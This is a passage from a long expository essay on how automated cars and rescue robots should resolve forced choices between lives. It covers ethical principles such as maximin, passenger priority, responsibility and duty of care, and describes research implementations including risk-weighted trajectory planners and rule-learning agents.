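Maximin can lead a robot to prevent far fewer expected deaths than it could. Suppose a rescue drone can reach only one of two places in time. In one, a badly injured man has a 90% chance of dying, which the drone's help would reduce to 80%. In the other, five people each have a 50% chance of dying, which its help would reduce to zero. The worst-off person faces a 90% risk if the drone helps the five, but an 80% risk if it helps the injured man. A drone following maximin therefore goes to him, preventing 0.1 expected deaths when it could have prevented 2.5.

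### Putting the passenger first

A car that gives absolute priority to its passenger would change lanes rather than brake, even if this reduced her risk only from 1% to zero and raised a cyclist's from zero to 60%. A manufacturer could prevent this by programming the car to ignore differences of a few percentage points in the passenger's risk, but the car would then need another principle to choose between braking and changing lanes.

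One argument for giving passengers priority is that the manufacturer sold them the car and may owe them more loyalty than it owes strangers. Another is that if people refuse to buy cars that might sacrifice them, they will keep driving themselves, and more people may die. But manufacturers are wary of defending the policy in public. According to the German motoring site Autohub, when a statement appeared to commit Daimler to this policy, the company said the statement had been misrepresented and that it had not decided in favour of the occupants.

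The problem with favoring passengers is that it shifts risk onto people outside the car. Bracanović quotes an example by Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues, who imagine two companies whose cars both prevent 80% of deaths, so that 20 remain out of every 100 earlier deaths. With the first company's cars, 10 passengers and 10 pedestrians die, while with the second company's cars, 2 passengers and 18 pedestrians die. Bonnefon and colleagues predict that customers would flock to the second company, but pedestrians can't choose which company's cars they encounter.

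Contissa and colleagues would let the passenger decide. Their "ethical knob" has an altruistic, an impartial and an egoistic setting. They think that a compulsory impartial setting might put people off automated cars, and that manufacturers left to themselves would favour passengers. The knob applies only when the passenger's life is at risk; if the choice is between people outside the car, the car minimises deaths.

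A more precise version of the knob runs continuously from 0 to 1. At position *x*, the car gives the passenger's life a weight of *x* and everyone else's a weight of 1 − *x*. It then multiplies each person's risk by that person's weight and chooses the option with the lowest total. At 0.6, the passenger's life counts one and a half times as much as a stranger's.

In the worked case, if the passenger chooses the impartial position of 0.5, the car hits the wall. If she values her own life at more than 1.2 times a stranger's, the car changes lanes, because 0.50 × 1.2 = 0.60. So a fairly mild preference for herself, which many people would think natural, is enough to shift all the danger to the cyclist.

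Extreme settings have worse results. Contissa and colleagues imagine a passenger who values his life at 99 times a stranger's. If swerving gives him a 2% chance of dying and going straight is certain to kill somebody else, the car goes straight. They suggest charging such passengers higher insurance premiums and leave regulators or courts to decide how much selfishness is acceptable.

A knob also recreates Gogoll and Müller's prisoner's dilemma, since each owner gains by choosing a more selfish setting than the others. A legal limit on the knob would reduce the damage, and *Autonomous Vehicles and Ethical Settings* (2022) likewise defends a hybrid of personal and mandatory settings. But the narrower the permitted range, the less the passenger decides. In the worked case, a legislature that capped the passenger's weight at 1.2 times a stranger's would have ruled out changing lanes for every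 passenger.

### Who created the danger?

The principles so far take no account of how anyone came to be in danger. Kauppinen, in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, thinks this is a serious omission. In his main example, three men race each other home from a party, jump over a wall without looking and land in front of a truck. The driver can't stop and can avoid them only by steering onto the footpath, where a man is walking back to work. Kauppinen thinks she must not do so, even though it would endanger one person instead of three.

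Kauppinen then replaces the three men with marathon runners. Misleading signs have sent them off the course, and they reasonably believe that the road is closed to traffic. They too jump a barrier in front of a vehicle, but in this case he thinks the driver should steer towards the one person, because nobody involved is responsible for the danger and the smaller number should bear it.

For Kauppinen, people are responsible for a dangerous situation if they meet three conditions:

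- They could have known that their action carried a real risk of creating it.
- They could have done something else at a reasonable cost.
- They acted voluntarily.

Such people are "liable" to the harm, which means that they have lost the right not to bear it, even if they don't deserve it. The men from the party are not bad people, but it would be unfair for a stranger to be harmed because they raced. Someone who can choose where the danger goes should normally direct it towards a liable person, ideally in proportion to that person's responsibility.

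Under this principle, the right option in the worked case depends on facts not in the table. If the pedestrians ran into the road recklessly, the car should brake and leave the risk with them. If they were crossing lawfully and the car's brakes failed, the car should hit the wall, because Kauppinen holds the passenger slightly liable. The passenger chose to travel in a heavy, fast machine that she knew might endanger others, and she could presumably have made the trip some other way. The cyclist did nothing to create the emergency, so the car should not change lanes in either version.

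Kauppinen argues that morality may allow a human driver to save her own life instead of steering into a ravine, because requiring the sacrifice would be too demanding. But the programmer of an automated car isn't in danger and has no special tie to the passenger, so he can't claim the same permission on the passenger's behalf. Kauppinen concludes that the car should, by default, put more of the risk on its user than on an innocent outsider.

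Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin deny that the user is responsible. They argue that she did nothing that other users of automated cars don't do, and was unlucky. Kauppinen replies that bad luck may free her from blame but does not make it fair for a bystander to bear the harm her trip causes.

Her choice of vehicle still seems relevant. Bhargava and Berkey (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, argue that under plausible conditions, driving an ordinary car instead of riding in an automated one will become like driving drunk instead of sober. If so, a passenger in an automated car has chosen the most responsible way to travel by road. Kauppinen could reply that she might have taken a train or stayed at home, but that reply is weak if she has a long commute and no railway.

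The practical difficulty is more serious, because a car would have to distinguish reckless partygoers from lost runners in a fraction of a second. People are fairly good at this because they can interpret behaviour and clothing, but Kauppinen thinks it is impossible for present and near-future vehicles. He takes this as a reason to restrict automated driving where cars interact closely with people, but one to weigh against the lives that automation would save. A car that guessed who was at fault might be worse than one that ignored fault, since a child running after a ball may look as reckless as an adult.

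### A duty of care to everyone

Gerdes and his collaborators at Ford have a proposal, set out in D'Amato et al. (2022), that doesn't require the car to judge anyone's state of mind. First, the car owes a strict duty of care to every road user and may not breach its duty to one to resolve a conflict with another. Its next priority is to avoid collisions, even if it must break a traffic rule. Otherwise, it obeys the traffic code.

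They translate these priorities into three zones around the car:

1. In the outermost zone, another road user's movements may force the car to brake or steer uncomfortably.
2. The next boundary marks the smallest distance that satisfies the duty of care. It depends on speed, the road surface and what others can reasonably expect.
3. The innermost boundary marks a collision, with some allowance for errors in the sensors.

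The car may cross a lane line when a collision is imminent, no lawful manoeuvre would prevent it and the new path does not breach the duty of care to anyone else. In the worked case, if the next lane were empty, the car should move into it, even across a double yellow line. Because the cyclist is there, the car must stay out of that lane.

If the pedestrians stepped out carelessly, the car should brake as hard as it can. Gerdes told Stanford HAI that the car should try to resolve the conflict with the person who caused it "without bringing other people into it". He also finds it unpalatable for cars to sacrifice their passengers to save a larger number of people, which appears to rule out steering into the wall.

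The rationale is a social contract. People who follow the rules of the road expect to travel safely, and the cyclist would have a justified complaint if a car hit her to solve someone else's problem. In *How Duty of Care Defines Society’s Top-Level Safety Requirement for Automated Vehicles*, Gerdes argues that this contract already gives designers a standard for how safe a car must be, though courts might not agree.

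The proposal resembles Kauppinen's, but the two differ over the lost marathon runners. Kauppinen would steer towards the single pedestrian because the runners are blameless. Gerdes would not, because the pedestrian on the pavement has broken no rule and is not part of the conflict, and the runners' excuse does not change the car's duty to him.

The duty's main weakness is that it ignores how much is at stake. Suppose changing lanes would only knock the cyclist off at walking pace and bruise her, while braking would still give each pedestrian a 40% chance of dying. The strict principle forbids the car to touch her. D'Amato and colleagues count any collision as harm, whatever its severity, so the car doesn't compare a bruise with two deaths. Public opinion may not support such a simple rule. In a representative German survey, Krügel and Uhl (2022) found that people's preferences differed significantly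 from mere collision avoidance.

Gerdes replies that nobody can know the outcome of a particular impact, so a car lacks the knowledge to weigh the bruise against the deaths. Gerdes and Thornton also suggest that in rare unavoidable collisions people might accept a worse outcome in return for cars that behave clearly and respect human life. This is persuasive when the car's estimates are poor, but much less so when the choice is between a collision at walking pace and one at 40 mph, since even crude sensors are enough to determine which is likely to be more dangerous.

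The principle is also of little help if the brakes fail while everyone is behaving properly, because no road user has created the conflict and every option seems to breach the car's duty to somebody.

### Drawing lots

A car could also choose at random. Rasmussen (2012), in *Should the probabilities count?*, describes a view that fairness requires a lottery, such as a coin toss, even when one group is larger, because the decision should not depend on adding people up. She extends the debate to cases where people's chances differ.

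Suppose the car in the worked case picks one of its three options at random, with equal chances. Before the draw, each pedestrian has a 13% risk of dying, the passenger 17% and the cyclist 20%. The highest individual risk is therefore half of what it would be if the car simply braked. Someone attracted to maximin might prefer this lottery to any of the three options, provided they judge each person's risk before the draw.

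A weighted lottery can make the risks equal. If the car has a 41% chance of braking, a 32% chance of hitting the wall and a 27% chance of changing lanes, each of the four people has about a 16% chance of dying. But the lottery raises expected deaths to 0.65, from 0.50 if the car always hits the wall. The cyclist could also object that an equal share of the risk isn't fair to her, because she had no part in the emergency.

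Kauppinen suggests setting each person's odds of being harmed to reflect their responsibility. In his example, a well-maintained car goes out of control through no fault of its user and must either crash into a ravine or hit a woman sunbathing in a park. The user is slightly liable and the woman is not, so ideally they would share the burden. They can't share a death, but the car could choose at random, perhaps with a 60% chance of the ravine and a 40% chance of hitting the sunbather.

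Lin considers a car that must hit one of two people of different ages. He thinks that choosing by age would be discrimination. He also dismisses refusing to choose and hitting both, which seems much worse than letting one of them die. But he finds random choice ethically troubling too, because it means choosing between lives without any deliberation when there may be reasons, however distasteful, to prefer one person.

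Lin's worry is strong when there is a good reason to prefer one outcome. It would be perverse to toss a coin between killing one blameless person and killing a hundred. But designers can deliberate first and use a lottery only if no acceptable reason remains. If age is a forbidden reason and the two people are alike in every permitted respect, a random choice is the result of deliberation and gives each an equal chance. The car must draw only once, because if it drew again with every sensor reading, it could waver as the Bristol robot did.

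### Injuries, and small risks to many people

Two problems remain whichever principle a designer chooses. The first is how to compare different kinds of harm, which the worked case avoids by counting only deaths. In reality, hitting the wall might leave the passenger paralysed, and the designer would again have to score paralysis against death.

A designer who doesn't want to put numbers on injuries can rank them instead. Kauppinen sketches a scheme with five classes of harm. Death is in the first class, serious permanent disability in the second, and damage to replaceable property in the fifth. The car first minimises the risk of death, and considers disabilities only if that risk is negligible. The designer doesn't have to say how many disabilities equal a death, but must set the threshold for a negligible risk, which also determines how the car trades disabilities against deaths. If the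 threshold is 0.1%, the car will paralyse ten people for certain to save one person from a 0.2% chance of dying.

Maximin can look more attractive when injuries differ in severity. Contissa and colleagues score the loss of the use of both legs at 0.6 and the loss of one leg at 0.3, on a scale where death is 1. In one hypothetical case, a car will certainly paralyse one pedestrian's legs if it goes straight on, and three passers-by will certainly lose a leg each if it swerves. Going straight on does less total harm, 0.6 against 0.9. Contissa and colleagues think equality might be a reason to swerve, since nobody would then lose the use of both legs, but they call this conclusion very debatable.

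The numbers also depend on who supplies them. Healthy people may rate paralysis as closer to death than people who live with it do. A panel drawn from either group would give the car an exact score, but the score would still reflect that group's judgment.

The second problem is whether small risks to many people can outweigh a large risk to one. Suppose the car has a fourth option of hitting a fuel tank, which would expose 1,000 people nearby to a 0.6% chance of death each. That is six expected deaths, so a car that minimises deaths would never do it. A car following maximin would hit the tank, because no individual's risk exceeds 0.6%. It would do the same with 10,000 people nearby and 60 expected deaths.

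Some limit on adding harms together still seems right. In Kauppinen's example, a driver must either permanently damage a cyclist's arm or start a rock slide that destroys a thousand parked cars and hurts nobody. He thinks the driver should start the rock slide, however much the cars are worth in total. Following the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve, he proposes that a harm should count only if it gives someone a strong enough claim compared with the competing claims. Losing a car is too minor to compete with losing the use of an arm.

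It is unclear how this proposal applies to the fuel tank. A 0.6% risk is minor compared with the passenger's 50% risk at the wall, so perhaps it shouldn't count. But about six people would probably die in the fire, and each would lose as much as the passenger would. More crash data wouldn't settle whether a person's claim depends on the risk they face beforehand or the harm they eventually suffer, because that is an ethical question.

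Goodall (2014), in *Vehicle Automation and the Duty to Act*, asks whether a car should accept a slight danger to its occupants to spare people outside it at least as much danger in total. This version of the problem is much more likely to arise on real roads. If small risks never counted, the number of people the car protected this way wouldn't matter.

### When the principles disagree

Much of the disagreement in the worked case is over whether to brake or hit the wall. Apart from lotteries, only passenger priority favours changing lanes. Changing lanes causes more expected deaths than hitting the wall, gives one person the highest risk and harms somebody uninvolved. A designer who is unsure which principle is correct can therefore rule out changing lanes with some confidence, unless he finds passenger priority very convincing.

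Choosing between the other two options is a problem of moral uncertainty, in which someone knows the relevant facts but not which moral view is right. The simplest method is to follow the principle that seems most likely to be correct. A designer with 40% confidence in minimising deaths, 25% in maximin, 25% in the duty of care and 10% in passenger priority would follow the first and program the car to hit the wall. But if the pedestrians stepped out carelessly, maximin and the duty of care both favour braking, and his combined confidence in those two is 50%, higher than his confidence in minimising deaths.

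Another method is to score each option under each principle, multiply each score by the designer's confidence in that principle, and add up the results for each option. In the table, the best available option under a principle scores 1 and the worst scores 0.

| Principle | Confidence | Brake | Wall | Next lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest expected deaths | 40% | 0 | 1 | 0.68 |
| Maximin | 25% | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
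| Duty of care | 25% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Passenger first | 10% | 0.98 | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted total | | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.37 |

This time the car brakes. The method uses every principle and accounts for how strongly each one favours an option, but the scores have no common unit. Suppose the designer decides that hitting the wall is only a partial breach of duty, because the passenger chose to get in, and scores it 0.4 instead of 0. The wall's total then rises to about 0.63, and the car hits the wall instead of braking. A principle that treats some act as infinitely wrong is a worse problem because it would dominate the total even if the designer had only 1% confidence in it.

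Engineers can also combine principles in a single program. Researchers in Munich have combined risk minimisation with priority for the people worst affected, according to IoT World Today's *Ethical Algorithm Developed for Self-Driving Vehicles*. Somebody still has to choose how much weight the program gives each principle.

These methods can make one designer's decision more consistent, but they don't give the designer the authority to impose those confidence levels on pedestrians who would choose different ones. If the people affected disagree, some public body has to choose between braking and the wall, and Gogoll and Müller's argument supports setting the same rule for every manufacturer. That body should also publish the rule before the cars are sold. Passengers can then decide whether to get into a car that may steer into a wall, although pedestrians in front of a car that brakes straight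 ahead have no such choice.

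## How have researchers built such choices into machines?

Once someone has chosen a principle, engineers have to turn it into software that can apply it in a fraction of a second. Some researchers write down duties and a procedure for ranking them. Others program the machine to score each possible path by the danger it creates for everyone nearby. Many driving systems instead learn from examples or rewards, and may contain no explicit rule for a forced choice. Nearly all tests so far have been in simulation.

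### Duties that can outweigh one another

In the 2000s, the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson began building programs based on the British philosopher W. D. Ross's idea that people have several prima facie duties, such as keeping promises and not injuring others. Each duty binds unless a stronger one outweighs it, but Ross gave no formula for deciding which is stronger. The Andersons tried to derive a formula from ethicists' judgments.

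In one of their first examples, a patient refuses a treatment, and a health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The program scores both actions from −2 to +2 on three duties: avoiding harm, doing good and respecting the patient's autonomy. Suppose, with invented scores, that trying again gets +2 for doing good and −1 for autonomy, while accepting the refusal gets −2 and +1. Trying again is then 4 points better on doing good and 2 points worse on autonomy.

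To decide whether the 4 points outweigh the 2, the program learns thresholds that reproduce ethicists' answers in cases on which they agree. It learned that the worker should try again if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause some harm or forgo a great benefit. GenEth, a later program by the Andersons, also learns principles from examples and uses them to justify decisions (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026, *Moral Rebel Agents*).

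The Andersons also put a learned principle into Nao, a small humanoid robot, which used it to decide when to remind a patient to take medicine and when to alert a doctor. The robot had plenty of time to decide, though, and somebody could correct most of its mistakes. The method also depends on ethicists agreeing about the training cases. They agree about many medical cases, but a forced choice between two lives is often hard because ethicists disagree about it.

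### A proof about an unmanned aircraft

Louise Dennis, who worked on the grid version of the Bristol rescue experiment, published a different approach with three colleagues in 2016. Their program makes decisions for an unmanned aircraft. When no ordinary plan will work, it compares the remaining plans by the ethical principles each would break and picks the "least unethical" one.

Suppose an aircraft that has lost power can reach a busy road, a field of cattle or a lake. Its designers have ranked three principles from most to least important: do not endanger people, do not harm animals, do not destroy property. Landing on the road breaks the first, landing in the field breaks the second, and ditching in the lake breaks only the third because it destroys the aircraft. The program chooses the lake, or the field if the lake is out of reach. Because it uses only the ranking, its designers don't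 have to give each harm a numerical value.

Dennis and her colleagues then analyzed the program with a model checker, software that examines every state a program can reach. They proved that the program always selects the least unethical plan available, given its ranking and its beliefs. This proof is stronger evidence about the program than any number of trial runs, which can miss a rare combination of circumstances.

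The proof doesn't show that the program's beliefs are true. If the aircraft's camera mistakes a campsite for an empty field, the program will apply its ranking correctly but choose the wrong place to land. Its ranking, like Gerdes and Thornton's ranking of collisions, also can't separate two options that break the same principle, such as landings on two busy roads.

### One person drowning, another in the way

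Dennis's aircraft starts with a complete ranking, but the agent in *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) can start with none and learn one from criticism. The paper adds this ability to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward.

The agent in their example delivers parcels across a river on a simulated grid. The only way over is a narrow bridge. People wander about and sometimes fall into the water, where they drown after a while unless the agent pulls them out. If the agent moves onto a square of the bridge where someone is standing, it pushes that person into the water. Two rules cover these dangers:

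- If a person is on the bridge, wait.
- If a person is drowning, rescue them.

Usually the agent can follow both. The dilemma arises when one person is drowning and another is standing on the bridge, blocking the only way to reach them. An agent that has learned both rules but no ranking proceeds as follows:

1. It finds that both rules apply.
2. It looks for a next move that satisfies both. There isn't one, because rescuing requires a step towards the bridge and waiting forbids it.
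3. Since neither rule outranks the other, it picks one at random. Suppose it picks waiting.
4. A filter, which the researchers call a moral shield, removes the step towards the bridge from the agent's options. The agent chooses from what is left, and stands still.
5. A "moral judge", who can be a human observer, tells the agent that it should have rescued the person because the person was drowning.
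6. The agent ranks the rescue rule above the rule it followed. In the same situation it will now go to the drowning person.

The judge gives feedback only after a wrong action. If the agent had happened to pick the rescue, it would have received none, and the rules would have stayed unranked. If the agent has an even chance of picking the rescue each time, it has a one in eight chance of still having no ranking after three such dilemmas. It learns the ranking only after leaving someone in the water, so it has to be trained in simulation.

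Unlike the lotteries that some philosophers defend as fair when people have equal claims, the agent's random choice here is made only because nobody has yet told it which of the two people has the stronger claim.

Baum and colleagues want the agent's action to be justifiable, meaning that the balance of reasons supports it, but they don't claim to know the right answer to the dilemma. They think people find it natural to criticise an action by giving a reason. The agent will adopt whatever ranking its judge teaches, so a judge who believed that the agent must never push anyone could teach it the opposite ranking.

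*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) considers an agent that has learned to put rescue first and therefore pushes one person off a bridge to save another from drowning. Dargasz thinks its reasoning is arguably sound. Foot's distinction between negative and positive duties suggests otherwise, because the agent has a negative duty not to push the person on the bridge and only a positive duty to help the one in the water.

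The push may not matter much on the grid if the agent can pull both people out in time, but a push into a fast river could kill somebody. The learned ranking is the same in both cases because the rules depend only on whether someone is on the bridge and someone is drowning. Dargasz discusses this neglect of consequences and their probabilities, and suggests that future agents could use expected outcomes to rank their reasons.

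The 2024 paper reported no tests. Dargasz then built a first version of the agent and ran it in several simulated bridge worlds, where it learned its duties from feedback and acted on them. She also found shortcomings in the design. The experiments show that the agent can learn a ranking, but not that a robot on a real riverbank could reliably tell a drowning person from a swimmer, because the simulation software gives the agent the morally relevant facts as labels.

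### What a rescue robot gives up by keeping its promises

A rescue robot may also have to choose between the person it was sent to save and people it finds on the way. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues built five versions of a rescue vehicle to compare different moral rules for making this choice. All five use the same planning software and differ only in the reasons that allow them to change a plan.

The simulated vehicle drives on a 20-by-20 grid with five victims, five hazard zones and one safe haven. Its user assigns it one of the victims. A victim dies unless the vehicle reaches them within 45 units of time. The vehicle can carry two victims at once, but it considers stopping for an extra victim only if that victim is within five squares. Driving into a hazard zone breaks a rule.

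The researchers ran each version on the same 1,000 random scenarios. In one set of runs, crossing a hazard square took six units of time instead of one. In the other, it took no extra time, so entering the square broke the rule but didn't slow the rescue. The table gives the results of the second set.

| Version | Stops for other victims | Avoids hazard zones | Protects the assigned rescue | Assigned victim saved |
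|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | No | No | No special check | 100% |
| Utilitarian | Yes | No | No | 63% |
| Deontic | No | Yes | No special check | 81% |
| Utilitarian-deontic | Yes | Yes | No | 51% |
| Dutiful | Yes | Yes | Yes | 81% |

The amoral version drives straight to its assigned victim and ignores everything else. When the hazard zones did not slow the vehicle, it saved that victim every time, while the deontic version's rule against entering them led to its victim's death in 19% of scenarios. When the hazards did slow the vehicle, the deontic version saved 81% of victims and the amoral one 73%, because driving around the hazards was often quicker. A hard constraint may therefore save lives or lead to deaths, depending on whether what it forbids is actually dangerous.

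The utilitarian version scores each situation by this formula:

*U* = 100 × rescued + 50 × on board − 100 × dead − hazard exposure − time

Picking up a victim five squares away adds 50 points, and on clear ground the time taken subtracts only about five, so the vehicle nearly always makes the detour. It compares its present score with its score just after the pick-up, so it does not account for the chance that its assigned victim will die later because of the delay.

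The dutiful version makes a detour only if it can still reach the assigned victim in time, and it makes at most one per mission. It rescued 1.54 victims on average, compared with 1.36 for the utilitarian-deontic version, which has the same rules without this check. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues conclude that keeping commitments is a separate part of moral decision-making. They may be right, but the check also makes the vehicle look further ahead, and a utilitarian version that predicted the whole mission might have rescued as many victims without any idea of commitment.

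The dutiful version would also refuse to abandon its assigned victim to save two others. The experiment can't show whether that is right. It also doesn't test a choice to injure somebody, because the vehicle never hurts a victim by driving and all its conflicts are about whom to help.

### A planner that weighs everyone's risk

Rules about duties work for choices among a few distinct actions, but a moving car can choose among thousands of slightly different paths. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes the Munich planner mentioned earlier, which compares such paths by the risk each one poses to every person it affects.

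Its measure of risk is the expected harm to each person from a collision:

*R* = *p* × *H*

For the probability *p*, a neural network predicts where each road user is likely to go. For the harm *H*, the planner first works out how abruptly the collision would change a person's speed. If road user A collides with road user B, the change for A is

Δ*v* = *m*_B ÷ (*m*_A + *m*_B) × √(*v*_A² + *v*_B² − 2*v*_A*v*_B cos α)

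where *m* is mass, *v* is speed and α is the angle between their directions. If a car of 1,500 kilograms hits a standing pedestrian of 75 kilograms at 10 metres per second, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 9.5 metres per second and the car's by about 0.5. The planner converts this change into a harm score between 0 and 1:

*H* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(*c*₀ − *c*₁Δ*v* − *c*_area))

Geisslinger and colleagues estimated the constants from American crash records, separately for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. The term *c*_area depends on which part of the vehicle is hit. The score is based on the probability of at least a serious injury, so the researchers don't have to say whether death is worse than lifelong disability. But the planner therefore treats two collisions as equally bad if both are equally likely to cause at least a serious injury, even if only one is likely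 to kill someone.

The planner then works in four steps:

1. It generates many possible paths and calculates everyone's risk on each.
2. It sorts the paths into four levels of validity. A path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk falls to a lower level.
3. It calculates a cost for each path on the highest level that has any. Normally this cost includes risk, comfort and progress. If no fully valid path exists, only risk counts.
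4. It follows the path with the lowest cost for a tenth of a second, then starts again.

In the case where a lorry shed its load and every option exceeded the 1% limit, this planner would move down a level and compare the options instead of rejecting them all.

The planner scores the risk of each path by combining several principles that philosophers have proposed. One term is the average risk, which favours paths with less total risk. Another is the average difference in risk between any two people, which favours equality. A third, which the researchers call maximin, is the greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely. The planner can also give less weight to the risk to people who are responsible for the danger, for instance by breaking a traffic rule, but it never ignores that risk entirely.

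Each term has a weight. In the 2022 simulations, all the principles had equal weight. In his dissertation, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Geisslinger derived weights from an online survey in which 247 participants with usable responses answered nine questions about distributing risk. The average weights were 0.53 for total risk, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for maximin. Most participants were men in their twenties and Germans were overrepresented, so Geisslinger doesn't present the figures as a social consensus.

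The next table applies the formula to the worked case of the two pedestrians, the passenger and the cyclist to show how much the weights matter. It treats every collision as certain and each chance of death as a harm score.

| Option | Average risk | Average difference | Greatest harm | Cost, equal weights | Cost, survey weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake straight ahead | 0.203 | 0.265 | 0.40 | 0.289 | 0.279 |
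| Steer into a wall | 0.125 | 0.250 | 0.50 | 0.292 | 0.271 |
| Steer into the next lane | 0.150 | 0.300 | 0.60 | 0.350 | 0.326 |

The car brakes with equal weights but hits the wall with the survey's weights. If the pedestrians ran out carelessly and the planner therefore halves their risk in the first term, the risk score for braking under the survey's weights falls to about 0.226, so the car brakes.

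### What 2,000 simulated scenarios showed

Geisslinger ran the planner with the survey's weights in 2,000 traffic scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection. Some were recorded on real roads and others were designed to be dangerous. He compared it with a selfish planner, which minimises only the automated car's own risk, and a baseline planner that ignores risk. Both planners that accounted for risk did better than the baseline for everybody.

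The ethical planner raised the automated car's average risk to 3.4 in 100,000, from 2.3 with the selfish planner, but reduced the risk to others, especially pedestrians and cyclists. Geisslinger also added up the harm scores of all the simulated collisions. Harm to the automated car was 0.51 higher with the ethical planner than with the selfish one, and harm to everyone else was 0.84 lower, so total harm fell from about 15.54 to 15.21. A planner based only on average risk had the lowest total, 14.90, so the ethical planner's additional principles slightly reduced overall safety.

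These differences are small. On a scale where 1 is the greatest possible harm to a person, 0.84 is less than one such injury across 2,000 scenarios, and a few crashes could account for it. The simulated road users followed fixed paths whatever the car did, so Geisslinger could not test the responsibility discount, which might decide many forced choices. The simulated car always followed its planned path exactly, and the planner's probabilities covered uncertainty about where others would go but not the chance that the sensors had missed someone.

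The next step for the team at the Technical University of Munich was to try the software on the road in a research vehicle called EDGAR (TUM, 2023). Even a long road test would provide little direct evidence about forced choices, because the vehicle would probably never face one. The test could show whether the risk estimates are accurate in ordinary traffic.

### Do the principles fit together?

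Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticised the planner in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, summarise the objection raised in the debate, which is that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that these principles may directly oppose each other in certain scenarios.

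The formula supports both complaints. Suppose one path gives each of two people a 10% risk, while another gives the first person a 10% risk and the second person none. The second path is better for one person and no worse for the other, but the equality term penalises it because their risks differ.

| Path | Average risk | Difference | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both people face 10% | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
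| Only one person faces 10% | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

If the greatest harm is the same on both paths and the principles have equal weight, the planner takes the first path and endangers the second person without benefiting anyone. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. The survey's weights avoid the result here because they give equality less than a quarter of the weight of average risk, but the principles still conflict whatever their weights.

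The maximin term is the clearest example of a principle taken out of its original context. Leben's version compares people's chances of survival, but the Munich version ignores the probability of a collision. Suppose one path has a 0.1% chance of a collision with a harm score of 0.9, and another has a 50% chance of a collision with a score of 0.8. Maximin selects the second path, although its risk is over 400 times as high. When Geisslinger ran a planner on this term alone, its highest risks for every group of road users were greater than those of planners based only on average risk or only on equality.

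Geisslinger replies to such worries in general terms, as an engineer who is trying to improve on existing planners and doesn't claim to have a perfect solution. His reply is a fair defence of the simulations, where the combined planner did reduce the danger to others. But it doesn't defend any particular choice between two people as well, because that choice may depend on a term that few ethicists would accept in that form.

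The planner also does not distinguish between killing and letting die. In a 2021 paper, Geisslinger and colleagues observe that a trolley has an initial setting, whereas a car's software actively calculates every path it might take. The planner scores staying in lane like any other path. This makes the planner simpler, but a cyclist in the next lane gets no extra protection for having been safe until the car turned. Only the responsibility discount could restore some of that protection, and only if someone else was at fault.

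### Risk as other people see it

Tolksdorf and colleagues also criticise the Munich planner for estimating risk only from the automated car's point of view, although the same manoeuvre can be more dangerous from someone else's. The car may have its overtaking manoeuvre planned exactly, while the driver it is passing cannot see it in a blind spot or predict what it will do. Their second claim, that the planner ignores differences in how badly each party would be hurt, is weaker. It seems wrong, since the planner's harm formula gives a pedestrian a much larger change in speed than the car that hits him.

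Their own planner estimates how well each road user can predict the car's next movements. It then minimises one of three quantities:

- an egoistic risk, calculated from the car's point of view
- an altruistic risk, calculated from everyone else's
- a collective risk, which is the average of the two

The researchers simulated 683 scenarios at junctions, in merging lanes and on a motorway, and ran each one seven times to cover different levels of uncertainty. The collective planner increased the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7% compared with the egoistic planner, and reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. The altruistic planner did worst overall because it put the car in considerable danger without consistently helping others much more than the collective planner did.

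Considering other people didn't always slow the car down. It merged into a narrow gap between two drivers when those around it could predict its movements well, and otherwise waited for a larger gap further back.

The researchers set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand because few good models of it exist. As in Munich, the other vehicles never reacted to the car, so even a driver modeled as surprised didn't brake or swerve. The results are also calculated risks, not injuries. Predictable driving is probably most useful before an emergency, when other people still have time to get out of the way. If a collision is certain, it makes little difference whether the victim expected it, and the planner has to compare injuries as any other planner would.

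### Cars that learn to drive

These planners contain formulas that an outsider can read and dispute. Many driving systems instead rely partly or wholly on neural networks. Engineers may train a network to imitate recorded human driving, or use reinforcement learning to reward good driving in a simulator. The finished network is a very large set of numbers, and nobody can look up in them what the car will do if it has to hit either five pedestrians or one cyclist.

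Some critics of the trolley problem conclude that it has nothing to offer the designers of such cars. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Trolley cases can guide a car only if the car can follow moral principles.
2. A car that has learned to drive follows patterns from its training, not principles.
3. Therefore, trolley cases cannot guide it.

Keeling rejects the argument because he thinks a car can behave as a principle requires without reasoning from it. Similarly, a driver who brakes for a child out of habit does what morality requires without thinking about duties.

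Designers can produce such behaviour through the reward function in reinforcement learning. If the function subtracts 100 points for any collision with a person, the car will learn to treat a bruise and a death alike. A designer who thinks killing is worse than letting die can subtract more points when the car steers into someone than when it fails to prevent another vehicle from hitting them. The trolley problem would then influence the rewards, much as it influences the utilities in Keeling's formula.

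Keeling's reply shows that learned behaviour can match a principle, but making it do so reliably is harder. Imitation is especially poor for teaching forced choices because the recordings contain so few of them. If a car has to choose whom to harm once in a billion miles, as in the earlier illustration, there is about a 76% chance that Waymo's 271 million driverless miles include no such choice. Engineers can create artificial examples, but they must decide which action to label as correct, and there are no agreed answers.

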